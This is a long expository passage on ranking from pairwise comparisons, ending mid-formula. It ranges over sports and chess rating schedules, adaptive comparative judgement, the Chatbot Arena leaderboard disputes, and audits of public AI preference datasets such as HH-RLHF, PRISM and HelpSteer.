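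Xing analysed 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots, which by the loop formula contain 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent loops. The cyclic part made up 4.2 per cent of the squared log-odds, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from chance. Chance would produce a share that large about 0.8 per cent of the time, so the misfit is probably real but small. Xing suggests that it arises because voters notice some differences between responses more easily than others, but acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce it. Condorcet's pattern can arise across prompts when one model is best at coding and another at poetry, just as it can across people with different tastes.

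*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.8 million Arena votes to compare the log-odds from direct contests between two models with those implied by the models' results against shared opponents. This amounts to checking the triangles that contain the pair. The two agreed closely for unrelated models, but direct contests between related models were more lopsided than their results against shared opponents implied. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their 7,797 decisive contests, but their results against other models implied only 60.3 per cent.

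Overall, in log-odds, votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted, and votes between different sizes in the same generation were 1.26 times as decisive. A possible reason is that two similar models differ in only a few details, so voters agree more about which is better. Bakshi and colleagues can't separate this from other explanations, such as differences between voters.

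None of this requires majority preferences to be cyclic. Correcting for the extra decisiveness barely changed the order of the leaderboard, and more flexible models that allow intransitive preferences predicted held-out votes almost no better than ordinary scores did. The correction matters mainly for testing whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between the two versions estimated that win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many the designer collected.

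## How sports and chatbot leaderboards arrange their contests

Sports leagues have long had to rank competitors who don't all meet. A knockout tournament with *n* teams has only *n* − 1 games, which is enough to pick a winner but leaves the order of the rest mostly undetermined. A round robin, in which every team plays every other, usually takes too many games for a large league. Most competitions fall between the two, and their schedules and results are public, so they provide a lot of evidence about what happens when some pairs rarely or never meet.

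The schedule matters most when each team plays few games. Osting, Brune and Osher (2014), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, contrast American baseball with college football. Each baseball team plays about 160 games and meets the others in its league about ten times on average. In college football, the 246 teams of the top division played 1,430 games in the 2011–12 season. That is an average of fewer than twelve games per team, so the average team met at most 5 per cent of the others.

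### Conferences that rarely meet

Osting and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the football schedule alone, without data on the teams' conferences. The clusters largely matched the conferences because teams play mostly within their own. The researchers then compared the real schedule with random schedules of about the same number of games, and with one that an algorithm built to make the algebraic connectivity as high as it could.

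| Schedule | Algebraic connectivity | Average variance of a score difference, real schedule = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole division, real | 0.70 | 100 |
| Whole division, random | 2.89 | 91 |
| Whole division, near-optimal | 6.63 | 82 |
| Top subdivision, real | 1.73 | 100 |
| Top subdivision, random | 3.50 | 97 |
| Top subdivision, near-optimal | 7.14 | 88 |

The first column gives Osting and colleagues' main result. With the same number of games, the near-optimal schedule had more than nine times the algebraic connectivity of the real one, and even random schedules had four times as much. But the last column, which follows from another measure they report, shows that rearranging the whole division's games would have lowered the average variance by only 18 per cent.

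The two columns differ because algebraic connectivity depends on the least precisely measured contrast, which here is between one group of conferences and the rest. Osting and colleagues show that the SWAC conference alone kept connectivity below 1.05. The limit set by a small group of teams is close to its number of outside games per team, so the SWAC's teams played about one outside game each. Suppose a conference's ten teams play ten outside games in total, all against evenly matched opponents. Even if we knew every difference within each group, the estimated gap between the conference and the outside teams would have a standard error of 0.63. If the conference won half of those games, a typical member's chance of beating a typical outsider could be anywhere from 22 to 78 per cent.

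The same schedule can rank teams within a conference fairly well but make its champion very hard to compare with another conference's. Osting and colleagues recommend more games between conferences, which is good advice for choosing national finalists. However, their analysis uses numerical results, such as winning margins, and treats every game as equally informative. If a ranking uses only wins and losses, the added games should also avoid obvious mismatches, which add little information.

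They also simulated doubling the top subdivision's 693 games. Rankings based on the original schedule put 35 per cent of pairs of teams in the wrong order. Adding random games lowered this to 30 per cent, and adding games that the algorithm chose lowered it to 27 per cent. Much of the improvement came from playing more games, and the remaining errors occurred because the simulated results were very noisy.

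In a larger dataset with a few weak links, choosing which pairs to compare can matter much more. Osting and colleagues turned Yahoo users' film ratings into comparisons by taking the difference between each user's ratings of two films. Adding 0.01 per cent more comparisons, chosen to join weakly connected groups of films, raised the algebraic connectivity by a factor of 2.2, while adding the same number at random had no appreciable effect.

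Football's Champions League has a well-connected schedule, but its first stage has too few games to rank closely matched clubs reliably. Since 2024, that stage has put 36 clubs in one table, and each plays eight others, two from each of four seeding groups. Clubs from the same country don't meet at this stage, so every game links two national leagues. Ignoring draws, the earlier rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 1 for the score difference between two clubs. If one club would beat another 62 per cent of the time, fitted scores would put it ahead only about 69 per cent of the time. A full round robin would raise that to about 85 per cent, but would take 630 games instead of 144.

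### Rating pools that drift apart

Chess ratings show what happens when groups rarely meet for years. Under the Elo system, which the international chess federation FIDE uses, a player with rating $R_i$ who meets one with rating $R_j$ has an expected score of

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with 400 points for each factor of ten in the odds. After the game, the player's rating changes by *K*(*s* − *q*), where *s* is the actual score and *K* is a fixed multiplier. Here too only differences between ratings matter, as *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) points out, so a rating of 1500 can mean something different in two groups of players who never meet.

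Improving juniors can cause such a shift. Imagine an isolated country with 100 adults and 100 juniors, all correctly rated 1500 by world standards. The juniors then improve by 200 points while the adults stay the same. If everyone has the same *K*, each game takes as many points from the loser as it gives to the winner, so the average stays at 1500. The ratings settle at 1600 for the juniors and 1400 for the adults. The 200-point gap is right, but everyone's rating is now 100 points too low.

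The error shows only when someone plays abroad. An adult rated 1400 who plays equally strong foreigners rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.36 per game but will average 0.5. With a *K* of 20, the adult gains an average of 2.8 points per game at first and needs about 25 games to halve the error. The foreign opponents lose the same number of points, although they played no worse than usual.

FIDE's data are consistent with this account. Wolf (2021), in *A look at the Elo ratings in the year 2021*, followed players who were 20 to 25 years old in 2015 and whose strength should have been fairly stable. Over five years, Indians with initial ratings between 1500 and 1800 lost 45 points on average, and those between 1800 and 2100 lost 40. Germans in the same bands gained 6 and 13. India had many juniors in its rating pool, and Wolf suggests that they took points from adults, which he calls an "island-effect".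 FIDE gives juniors a *K* of 40, which adds points to the pool when they improve, but apparently not enough to prevent these losses.

When isolated groups of players meet, their ratings change quickly. Perea (2023), in *Which countries have the most inflated Elo ratings?*, added up the rating changes of 1,355 young players from 85 countries at the 2022 world youth championships. Sri Lankans gained an average of 118 rating points, Vietnamese 105 and Indians 69, while Danes lost 113 and Spaniards 79. With a *K* of 40, India's gain means that its players scored on average about 1.7 game points more than their ratings predicted.

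These figures don't separate the effect of isolation from that of ratings lagging behind players' strength. Perea suggests that players from the countries that gained had fewer rated tournaments, so their ratings hadn't caught up. That could happen even in a country whose players often met foreigners. Wolf's adults are better evidence of isolation, though his highest band included only 31 Indians, and some may simply have played less seriously as they got older. vladchess, in *FIDE rating changes*, also attributes the disparities to national pools whose players seldom travel. In a simulation on the chess site Lichess, newcomers start at whatever level their country's ratings have reached, then bring that error into their games abroad.

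Ratings in an isolated pool can also be too high. According to the chess blog quahsengsun4chess (1999), Myanmar had six internationally rated players in January 1997, the highest at 2360. Its players then held many tournaments among themselves, and some ratings rose so far that a German magazine warned the country could produce the world's number one. Experts argued in The Week in Chess over whether the ratings had been earned honestly. Games within Myanmar couldn't settle the question because they only compared its players with each other. Newcomers whose first rating is above their true strength will lose points to established players, which raises the top ratings even if nobody cheats.

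Human chess players and chess programs formed another pair of pools. When *Giraffe* (2015) described a new chess program, the world champion was rated 2853 and the best programs above 3200. The formula converts that gap into an expected score of at least 88 per cent for those programs, but this figure was uncertain because people and programs had played too few official games to establish how their rating scales were related.

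### Pairing players on equal scores

Most schedules are fixed in advance, but some organisers choose each round's pairs from the results so far. *The Stable Roommates Problem and Chess Tournament Pairings* (Kujansuu, Lindberg and Mäkinen, 1995) describes the *Swiss system* as the usual choice when a chess tournament has far more players than rounds. The system pairs players with equal scores, so after the first round winners play winners and losers play losers. The games become more even, and therefore more informative, without anyone needing to know the players' strength beforehand.

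Swiss pairing looks only at points, so it treats a newcomer and a veteran on the same score alike. Glickman and Jensen (2005), in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, also take into account how much the organiser already knows. Their method starts with a probability distribution for each player's score, which may come from past results. For every possible pair, it calculates how much the result is expected to change those distributions, measured by Kullback–Leibler information. For a win-or-lose game, this expected gain is

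$$G_{ij} = h\big(\text{E}[p_{ij}]\big) - \text{E}\big[h(p_{ij})\big]$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that *i* beats *j*, E averages over the scores the organiser thinks possible, and $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of a result in bits. The first term is the total uncertainty about the result, and the second is what would remain if the organiser knew both scores. A game between two players whose scores are known to be equal has a completely unpredictable result but a gain of zero, because the organiser would learn nothing about the players from it.

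Everyone plays once per round, so the organiser pairs the players in the way that gives the largest total gain, even if that leaves out some of the pairs with the highest individual gains. Computer scientists call this a maximum-weight matching and have fast algorithms for finding it. After the round, the organiser updates the distributions and repeats the process.

Suppose an organiser has to pair up two established players, whose scores have a variance of 0.1, and two newcomers, whose scores have a variance of 1. If the organiser expects all four to be equally good, pairing each newcomer with an established player yields a total of 0.29 bits of information, compared with 0.26 for pairing the newcomers with each other and the established players with each other. If the organiser expects the established players to be two points stronger, the mixed pairs yield only 0.17 bits, so the second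 arrangement is better.

In simulations, Glickman and Jensen's method did better than random and Swiss pairing when there were at least 16 rounds. Few Swiss chess tournaments last even ten rounds, so the advantage matters more to someone who can collect many judgements per item than to most tournament organisers.

### What adaptive pairing leaves out

Schools and exam boards use similar methods to mark essays by comparison. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), Alastair Pollitt, formerly of Cambridge Assessment, proposed *adaptive comparative judgement*, in which judges mostly compare scripts of similar estimated quality. Pollitt claimed that it needed fewer judgements than random pairing to achieve the same reliability.

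The method makes estimated differences between similar scripts more precise, but those between very different scripts less precise. Suppose 100 scripts have scores spread evenly over four points, and each script takes part in about ten judgements. If judges compare each script only with the five nearest scripts on either side, the difference between two neighbours has a standard error of about 0.9. With random partners, it would be about 1.1 in the middle of the range. But the standard error of the gap between the best and worst scripts would be 2.9, compared with about 1.3 for random partners, because every chain of comparisons linking them passes through many intermediate scripts.

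Real adaptive schemes usually begin with random pairs, so the imbalance is smaller than this. Still, pairwiseLLM's *adaptive pairing*, a method for ranking texts, gives up even coverage of the scale for more precision among closely ranked items, as its developers acknowledge. Their companion document, *Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design*, reserves some comparisons in each round to link ordinary items to a small, changing set of reference items. These links serve the same purpose as games between football conferences.

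Adaptive pairing also makes some checks harder. Comparing only neighbours produces plenty of small loops, but no loop that includes both a close pair and a distant one. An analyst couldn't tell whether people choose the best script over the worst as often as the scores predict, or find a cycle that runs from the top of the range to the bottom. There would also be few clear-cut pairs, which are best for measuring each judge's reliability. And if no set of scores fits the choices, close pairs influence the scores more under adaptive pairing than under random pairing.

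A further problem is that adaptive pairing can make random results look reliable. Exam researchers often report reliability as

$$\frac{V - E}{V}$$

where *V* is the variance of the estimated scores and *E* is the part that the analyst attributes to random error. Take eight equally good essays, and suppose the judges in effect toss a coin each time. The true reliability is zero. Now run three Swiss rounds, with the essays in two halves of four that meet only in the last round. For simplicity, count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and fit the scores by least squares.

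With a fixed schedule of the same shape, *V* would average 0.30, all of it error, and the reliability would be about zero. With Swiss pairing, *V* averages 0.60. The usual error formula depends only on which pairs met, so *E* is still 0.30 and the reported reliability is about 0.5. *V* is higher because essays that were lucky in the first round meet other lucky essays in the second, so the second round provides no evidence that the first-round winners were no better than the losers.

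The effect should shrink as judgements accumulate, and a model that accounts for the order of the results can avoid it. A simple safeguard is to have judges compare some randomly chosen pairs and leave those results out of the fit. If the scores predict those results no better than chance, the reported reliability is wrong. *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2020) develops a selection rule that, like Glickman and Jensen's, allows for uncertainty about the scores, so an essay's early luck has less influence on which essays it is compared with. The exam board AQA's *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* argues that many existing adaptive algorithms lack formal justification, which raises concerns about fairness. It proposes choosing pairs by the D-criterion instead, starting from cyclic designs like David's.

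### Choosing pairs for a reward model

Developers can use the same idea to decide which pairs of responses annotators should see. Suppose a reward model scores responses as a weighted sum of features, and the developer's uncertainty about the weights has covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If *q* is the difference between two responses' features, the uncertainty about their score difference is $q^{\top}\Sigma q$. When that uncertainty is small, the expected gain from one judgement is proportional to

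$$p(1-p)\; q^{\top}\Sigma q$$

The first factor favours close pairs, and the second favours pairs that differ in features whose value the model hasn't yet learned. Unlike a chess game, one judgement then improves the score estimates for many other responses that share those features. Developers can't compute $\Sigma$ exactly for a large neural network, but they can train several reward models and look for pairs on which the models' scores disagree.

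A predicted choice close to 50–50 is not enough reason to choose a pair. If annotators are evenly divided over length, the model may predict an even split with great confidence, and another thousand judgements would barely change that prediction. The second factor guards against choosing such pairs, but it measures only uncertainty about the model's weights. If the model has no separate weights for different types of annotator, the rule won't prioritise the pairs that would distinguish them.

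### Which chatbots get the votes

Chatbot leaderboards resemble a sports league that new teams join every week and old teams leave without notice. On Arena, the operator decides how often each model appears. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models, between January 2024 and April 2025. It criticised how often the operator showed different models and how the operator retired them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

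Singh and colleagues define a model's sampling rate as the share of a day's contests in which it appears. The highest rate they observed for any model from Google or OpenAI was 34 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for xAI, 18 per cent for Meta and 3.3 per cent for Reka. A model that appears ten times as often gets a confidence interval about a third as wide.

The tenfold difference probably overstates the typical gap. The rates come from about 5,800 contests collected over three months, or about 65 a day if the researchers collected them evenly. In a sample that small, a model with a true daily rate of 20 per cent would, by chance, reach about 32 per cent on its busiest day. A provider with several models also has more chances to record a high maximum. But chance can't explain why the peak for some providers was so low, and the operator doesn't deny that it favours some models.

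LMArena explained in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve visitors' experience. This also collects more votes on the models whose rankings are likely to be closest. But visitors may enjoy good responses from two models whose relative strength is already well known, while the extra comparisons would be more useful for ranking a new model with few votes.

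Arena's researchers had themselves published a rule for this in 2024. It shows a pair with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat v}{m}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat v}{m+1}}$$

where *m* is the pair's number of votes so far and $\hat v$ is the estimated variance of a single vote's contribution to its win rate. This is how much one more vote should narrow the pair's confidence interval. For equal variances, a pair with 100 votes would appear about 32 times as often as one with 1,000. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that the operator used the rule, and urged it to do so. The rule would spread votes more evenly, but it looks at each pair separately. It would keep showing a pair with few direct votes even if results against shared opponents had already measured the difference well. Choosing pairs by the variance of their fitted score difference would avoid this.

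Sampling also affects how much data each developer receives, since developers can see the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture that was 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena replied that this test has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. That objection fairly limits claims about the size of the effect, but about 7 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 did appear again word for word in January.

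Part of the dispute was only about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a claim that open models had 8.8 per cent of the data and put the share at 40.9 per cent. Singh and colleagues' paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and a further 29.7 per cent for models with downloadable weights. The total, 38.6 per cent, is close to LMArena's figure.

The two sides also disagreed about private tests. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants before launching Llama 4, and argued that publishing only the best result inflates the score. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it fades as new votes arrive. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high.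 Fewer votes per variant would increase the inflation. LMArena promised to label a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes if its developer had tested more than ten variants at once.

### When models leave the leaderboard

Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as silently retired, meaning their sampling rates had fallen almost to zero, although the operator's code listed only 47 as retired. About 88 per cent of models with downloadable weights had been retired, compared with 80 per cent of proprietary ones. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

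A retired model's old votes stay in the data, so they still link the models it was compared with. If every vote followed the same Bradley–Terry model, the retired model's score would stay valid but stop getting more precise. Singh and colleagues describe two ways this can fail.

The graph might become disconnected if new models are never compared with any model linked to the old ones. In a simulation with seven models and 2,000 votes, the ranking from a sparse, disconnected graph misplaced four models, while the ranking from a dense graph was entirely correct. This illustrates the need for a connected graph, but Singh and colleagues did not find that Arena's real graph was disconnected. The graph stays connected as long as each new model is compared with some already on the leaderboard, though it may come to resemble a long chain of generations.

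Even a long chain would add little random error with this many votes. If each generation had 3,000 votes against the one before, each link would add a standard error of about 6 Elo points, and a chain of ten links would have a standard error of about 20.

Changes in what visitors ask are a more serious problem. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave four models different strengths on two tasks. Model B, for example, beat model D 90 per cent of the time on the first task but only 20 per cent on the second. Most early votes were on the first task and most later ones on the second. When D left halfway through, the models' ranking changed because D's results came mainly from the first task, where it was weak against B.

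The ranking without retirement, which Singh and colleagues call the true one, is an average over their simulation's mixture of early and late prompts. Someone who wanted to know which model was best on the later prompts might prefer to drop the early votes. But the simulation shows that a retired model's score can mean something different from a current model's, even though they appear in the same list.

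### How many votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, asked how few votes someone would need to remove to change a leaderboard. Testing every possible set of votes would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and refitted the scores. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003 per cent) swapped the top two models, both early versions of GPT-4. In both removed votes, a visitor had preferred a model ranked 43rd or 45th to the one in second place.

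Such upsets have the most influence because they are so unlikely given the scores. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, each contributing 0.2 to a total information of 1,000. Removing a loss that had only a 5 per cent chance of happening raises the model's score by about 0.95/1,000, or 0.16 Elo points. Removing two such losses raises it by about a third of a point, while the score's standard error is about 5.5 points. If removing two votes changes the order, the models were practically tied, and an ordinary confidence interval would have shown that.

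The percentage of votes that must be removed to reverse a ranking is also a poor measure of how trustworthy a dataset is. If two models with 5,000 votes each differed by two standard errors, removing about 90 upsets would still reverse their order. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, that is under 0.2 per cent. As a dataset grows, a lead of the same number of standard errors corresponds to a smaller gap, so a smaller share of the votes has to be removed to reverse it.

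Huang and colleagues could change the top team in a large basketball dataset by removing 17 of 109,892 records (0.016 per cent), but in a tennis dataset they had to remove 6 of 278 matches (2.2 per cent) to change the top player. They had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7 per cent) to change the top model in MT-Bench's human judgements. They suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it has carefully written questions and expert annotators. It also has only six models, with a clear winner, which may be enough to explain the difference. Their method is still useful for finding the votes that most affect the ranking, so that someone can check them for mistakes or manipulation.

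### A game has no annotator

Sport is a good guide to which pairs to compare, but not to who should judge them. Two spectators at a chess game will record the same winner, but two people who read the same pair of responses may prefer different ones. A sports schedule can balance home advantage, much as a preference study can balance the order of responses, but sport has no equivalent of an annotator's taste. A preference dataset could therefore have an excellent comparison graph even if a different group of people judged each part of it.

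A leaderboard's audience can change over time. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1 per cent of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model that left in 2023 and one that arrived in late 2024 were therefore judged by different visitors asking different questions. The two can still be compared through models present in both periods, but if the new visitors have different tastes, part of the estimated gap comes from the change of audience.

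An operator could measure that change by keeping a few old models in circulation. With 1,000 votes on the same pair in each period, the operator would detect a shift of 6 percentage points in one model's win rate against the other about four times in five. But some visitors would then see responses from outdated models, which LMArena tries to avoid by preferring to show the best ones.

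## Checking what an existing preference dataset can reveal

Most people who train or test models on preference data use data that someone else collected. They can't change which pairs the annotators saw, but they can use a few counts from the released files to work out what the design identifies. These counts are best done before fitting a model, because a fitted model produces scores even when the data don't determine them.

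### Eight counts

A prompt may appear in several records, so an analyst can first group the records by prompt and count the different responses to each. The next step is to build the comparison graph for the whole dataset and count its connected parts, its independent loops (pairs − items + connected parts) and the judgements on each pair. The analyst can also check whether the file identifies the annotators and, if it does, count how many different pairs each one judged, how many pairs more than one person judged, and how many pairs the same person judged twice.

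| Count | Warning sign | What the choices alone then can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | Two | Any inconsistency among responses to that prompt |
| Connected parts | More than one | Score differences between the parts |
| Independent loops | None | Whether any set of scores fits the choices |
| Judgements per pair | One | How strongly people prefer the winner |
| Annotator identities | None | Whether two judgements came from the same person |
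| Pairs per annotator | One | Which preferences go together |
| Overlap | None | Whether people disagree about any particular pair |
| Repeats | None | How much of the disagreement is people's own wavering |

Individual labels are more informative when the dataset also records who gave each one. Suppose the same three people label 100 pairs, and every pair splits two to one. The same person might dissent every time, which would suggest an unusual taste, or the three might take turns, which would look more like noise. Without a consistent ID for each annotator, we can't tell which happened.

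Counting the raw records is important because cleaning often removes the disagreement an auditor is looking for. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared two responses to each prompt. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair, dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even those three were far apart, and dropped a further 22 per cent whose average rounded to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

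The same filter would make random answers look reliable. If three annotators chose the better response by tossing coins, the filter would drop every pair on which they disagreed, and the remaining quarter would show perfect agreement. The share of pairs removed is therefore better evidence about the annotators than their agreement on the rest. Here the filter removed roughly 30 per cent, far fewer than the 75 per cent expected from coin tosses.

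### Seven public datasets

The table applies the counts to some widely used datasets. It leaves out repeats, since none of the published designs includes planned ones.

| Dataset | Responses shown together | Judgements on each set | Information about annotators | Independent loops in a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 1 | None | 0 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 1 per criterion, by an AI judge | AI judge only | 3, from ratings |
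| PRISM | Up to 4 | 1 | Identity and profile | Up to 3, from ratings |
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 | Individual labels, crowd or expert | 0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | 3 to 5 | Individual labels | 0 |
| HelpSteer3 | 2 | Up to 3 | Individual labels | 0 |
| Community Alignment | 4 | 10 or more for 2,582 sets | Linked answers, demographics | Up to 3, from favourites |

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, reveals the least about its annotators. *Helpful and Harmless AI Alignment Training Improves Performance*, HackerNoon's repost of the paper, describes how crowdworkers talked with language models and chose between responses at each step of the conversation. The copy listed by Baselight has only two columns, for the chosen and the rejected text. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) uses the dataset as a comparison case with relatively uniform preferences because it has no subgroup labels. But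 crowdworkers who disagreed deeply could have produced a dataset with the same two columns, so the missing labels are not evidence of uniform preferences.

PRISM has the opposite strengths. It has over 1,500 annotators, with demographic details and value profiles, and each can be followed across conversations. But only one person judged each conversation, so if one annotator favours cautious answers and another favours bold ones, they may have different tastes or may simply have asked different questions. (PRISM does contain accidental near-repeats, which Ghafouri and colleagues used to study inconsistency.)

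In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues released individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with the help of the datasets' creators, who had previously published only aggregated labels. Wang and colleagues had also added pairwise preferences to HelpSteer2, so Jha's description of it as having only aggregated scores and no pairwise preferences is out of date. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* presents the HelpSteer3 dataset as a follow-up to HelpSteer2. According to HyperAI's *HelpSteer3 Human Preference Dataset*, it has 40,476 pairs, with a separate preference score from each of up to three annotators.

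Community Alignment comes closest to passing all eight counts. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected its 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Many annotators took part in several conversations, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. Researchers can therefore study both how people disagree about the same responses and which preferences tend to occur in the same person.

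MultiPref suits comparisons between crowdworkers and experts, while PRISM and Community Alignment suit work on individual tastes. None of the seven datasets is good for measuring how much people waver or for finding cyclic preferences in individuals, even where the table lists loops.

### Pairs made from ratings, rankings and favourites

The loops in UltraFeedback and PRISM come from ratings. If someone rates three responses 5, 3 and 1, an analyst can turn the ratings into three pairs, but those pairs can never form a cycle because numbers have an order. The same is true of a ranking. The absence of cycles in one annotator's derived pairs therefore results from the format, and we can't infer from it whether direct choices would be consistent.

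Even if each person's ratings are consistent, pairs derived from several people's ratings can form a cycle when those people disagree, as in Condorcet's example.

Ratings also hide small preferences. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each of two responses from 1 to 5 and then choose between them. When the two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still had an overall preference in 45.5 per cent of cases. In the researchers' early experiments, pairs derived from ratings were comparatively poor for training Bradley–Terry reward models.

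The format may also partly explain why annotators disagree more in some datasets than in others. Zhang and colleagues found fewer diverging preferences in HelpSteer2 than in MultiPref, but they calculated the HelpSteer2 preferences from differences in ratings. Annotators who would have chosen opposite responses may have given both the same score.

When people pick a favourite from four responses, analysts often record that the favourite beat each of the other three. The three pairs from one person's choice all include the favourite, so they form no loops. Treating them as independent judgements also overstates the evidence, so an auditor should count them as one choice. When the four responses are equally liked, counting the pairs separately doubles the apparent information and makes the confidence intervals about 30 per cent too narrow.

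If annotators' tastes differ, derived pairs may not match what they would choose in direct comparisons. In the earlier population, half the annotators give a long, a medium and a short response scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them the reverse. If they compare the long and medium responses directly, they split evenly. But if they pick a favourite from all three, 44 per cent pick the long one and 12 per cent the medium one, so the long response beats the medium one in 79 per cent of the derived pairs that compare them. The short response beats the medium one just as often, so the derived pairs make a division in taste look like a general preference for both long and short responses over medium ones.

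The scores in such a set are also finite only if every response is at least one annotator's favourite. If ten annotators choose among four equally liked responses, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one response gets no votes. Sets with only ten annotators are therefore better for measuring average disagreement than for scoring individual responses.

### Why every prompt is an island

If annotators see two responses per prompt, and each prompt appears once, the comparison graph is a set of separate lines, each joining two responses. A dataset with 10,000 prompts has 10,000 pairs, 20,000 responses and 10,000 connected parts, so the number of loops is 10,000 − 20,000 + 10,000 = 0. Adding prompts creates more connected parts without joining any of them.

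If each of the same 10,000 prompts had four responses and the dataset included all six pairs, the comparisons would form 30,000 independent loops but still 10,000 connected parts. If a developer kept only the best response and one other for each prompt, no loops would remain.

The scores on different islands have no common zero. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and add any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Then

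$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

so every predicted choice stays the same. Suppose two answers to a medical question score 2.0 and 1.2, and two poems written for another prompt score 0.5 and −0.3. In both cases the better response should win 69 per cent of the time. Adding 10 to both poems' scores would not change that prediction, but would put the worse poem far above the better medical answer.

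Often this doesn't matter. Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt uses only differences within the prompt. So does the standard form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. Adding $c(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

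Choices between responses to the same prompt don't justify comparing scores across prompts. A developer makes such a comparison when discarding every training example that scores below 1, or when concluding from a chatbot's average scores that it is better at poetry than at medicine.

An auditor can sometimes connect the graph by making each item a language model instead of a single response. MultiPref's comparisons involve only six models, so many prompts contribute to each model's score. Chatbot leaderboards use the same method, which assumes that one score describes a model across all the prompts. An auditor can't do this with HH-RLHF's two columns, because they don't record which model wrote each response.

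### How a reward model joins the islands

A reward model applies the same features to every prompt, so comparisons on one prompt can affect its scores on others. Suppose it scores each response using a weighted sum of three features: how detailed the response is, how friendly it is and whether the prompt is medical. If annotators consistently choose the more detailed answer to coding questions, the model gives detail a positive weight. It will then also score condolence messages higher for being detailed, even if nobody has compared any.

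The third weight illustrates the missing zero. Both responses to a medical prompt have the same value for that weight's feature, so the feature cancels in every comparison. Training on the choices therefore leaves the weight at its starting value, unless a penalty pulls it towards zero. A neural network's scores can contain a similar component that depends only on the prompt, even though the network has no separate weight labelled "medical".

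The link between prompts is therefore an assumption of the model. If people want detail in code but brevity in condolences, the model needs different weights for the two kinds of prompt, and judgements on one are then less useful for predicting choices on the other. Comparing the model's predictions with people's choices on a new kind of prompt can test whether detail has the same effect there. Choices between responses to the same prompt can't test the overall level of the scores.

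*MixDPO* shows how much can depend on this assumption. Imai and colleagues allow the strength of preferences to vary, replacing the logistic curve $\sigma(\Delta)$ with the average of $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ over a distribution of strengths $\beta$. Suppose a response wins 70 per cent of judgements. The ordinary curve fits this with a score gap of 0.85. If half the judgements have a strength of 0.5 and half have a strength of 1.5, a gap of 0.89 fits equally well. When each prompt has only two responses and each response's score can take any value, no number of judgements can distinguish the two explanations.

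In practice, the way the language model shares features across prompts separates them. The method improved one small model's overall performance by 11.2 points in their tests, so it may be useful for training. But the distribution it fits doesn't necessarily describe how people's preferences vary.

### Measuring connectivity through features

Counting connected parts is too strict a test for a reward model, because what the model learns from one prompt can apply to another. Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure of connectivity that accounts for the features prompts share. It tests whether two reward models could agree on nearly all the training pairs but disagree about the responses in a test set.

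Let $f$ and $g$ be any two scoring functions that the reward model could learn, and let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the score differences they assign to a pair. In its general form, the measure is

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\text{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\text{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

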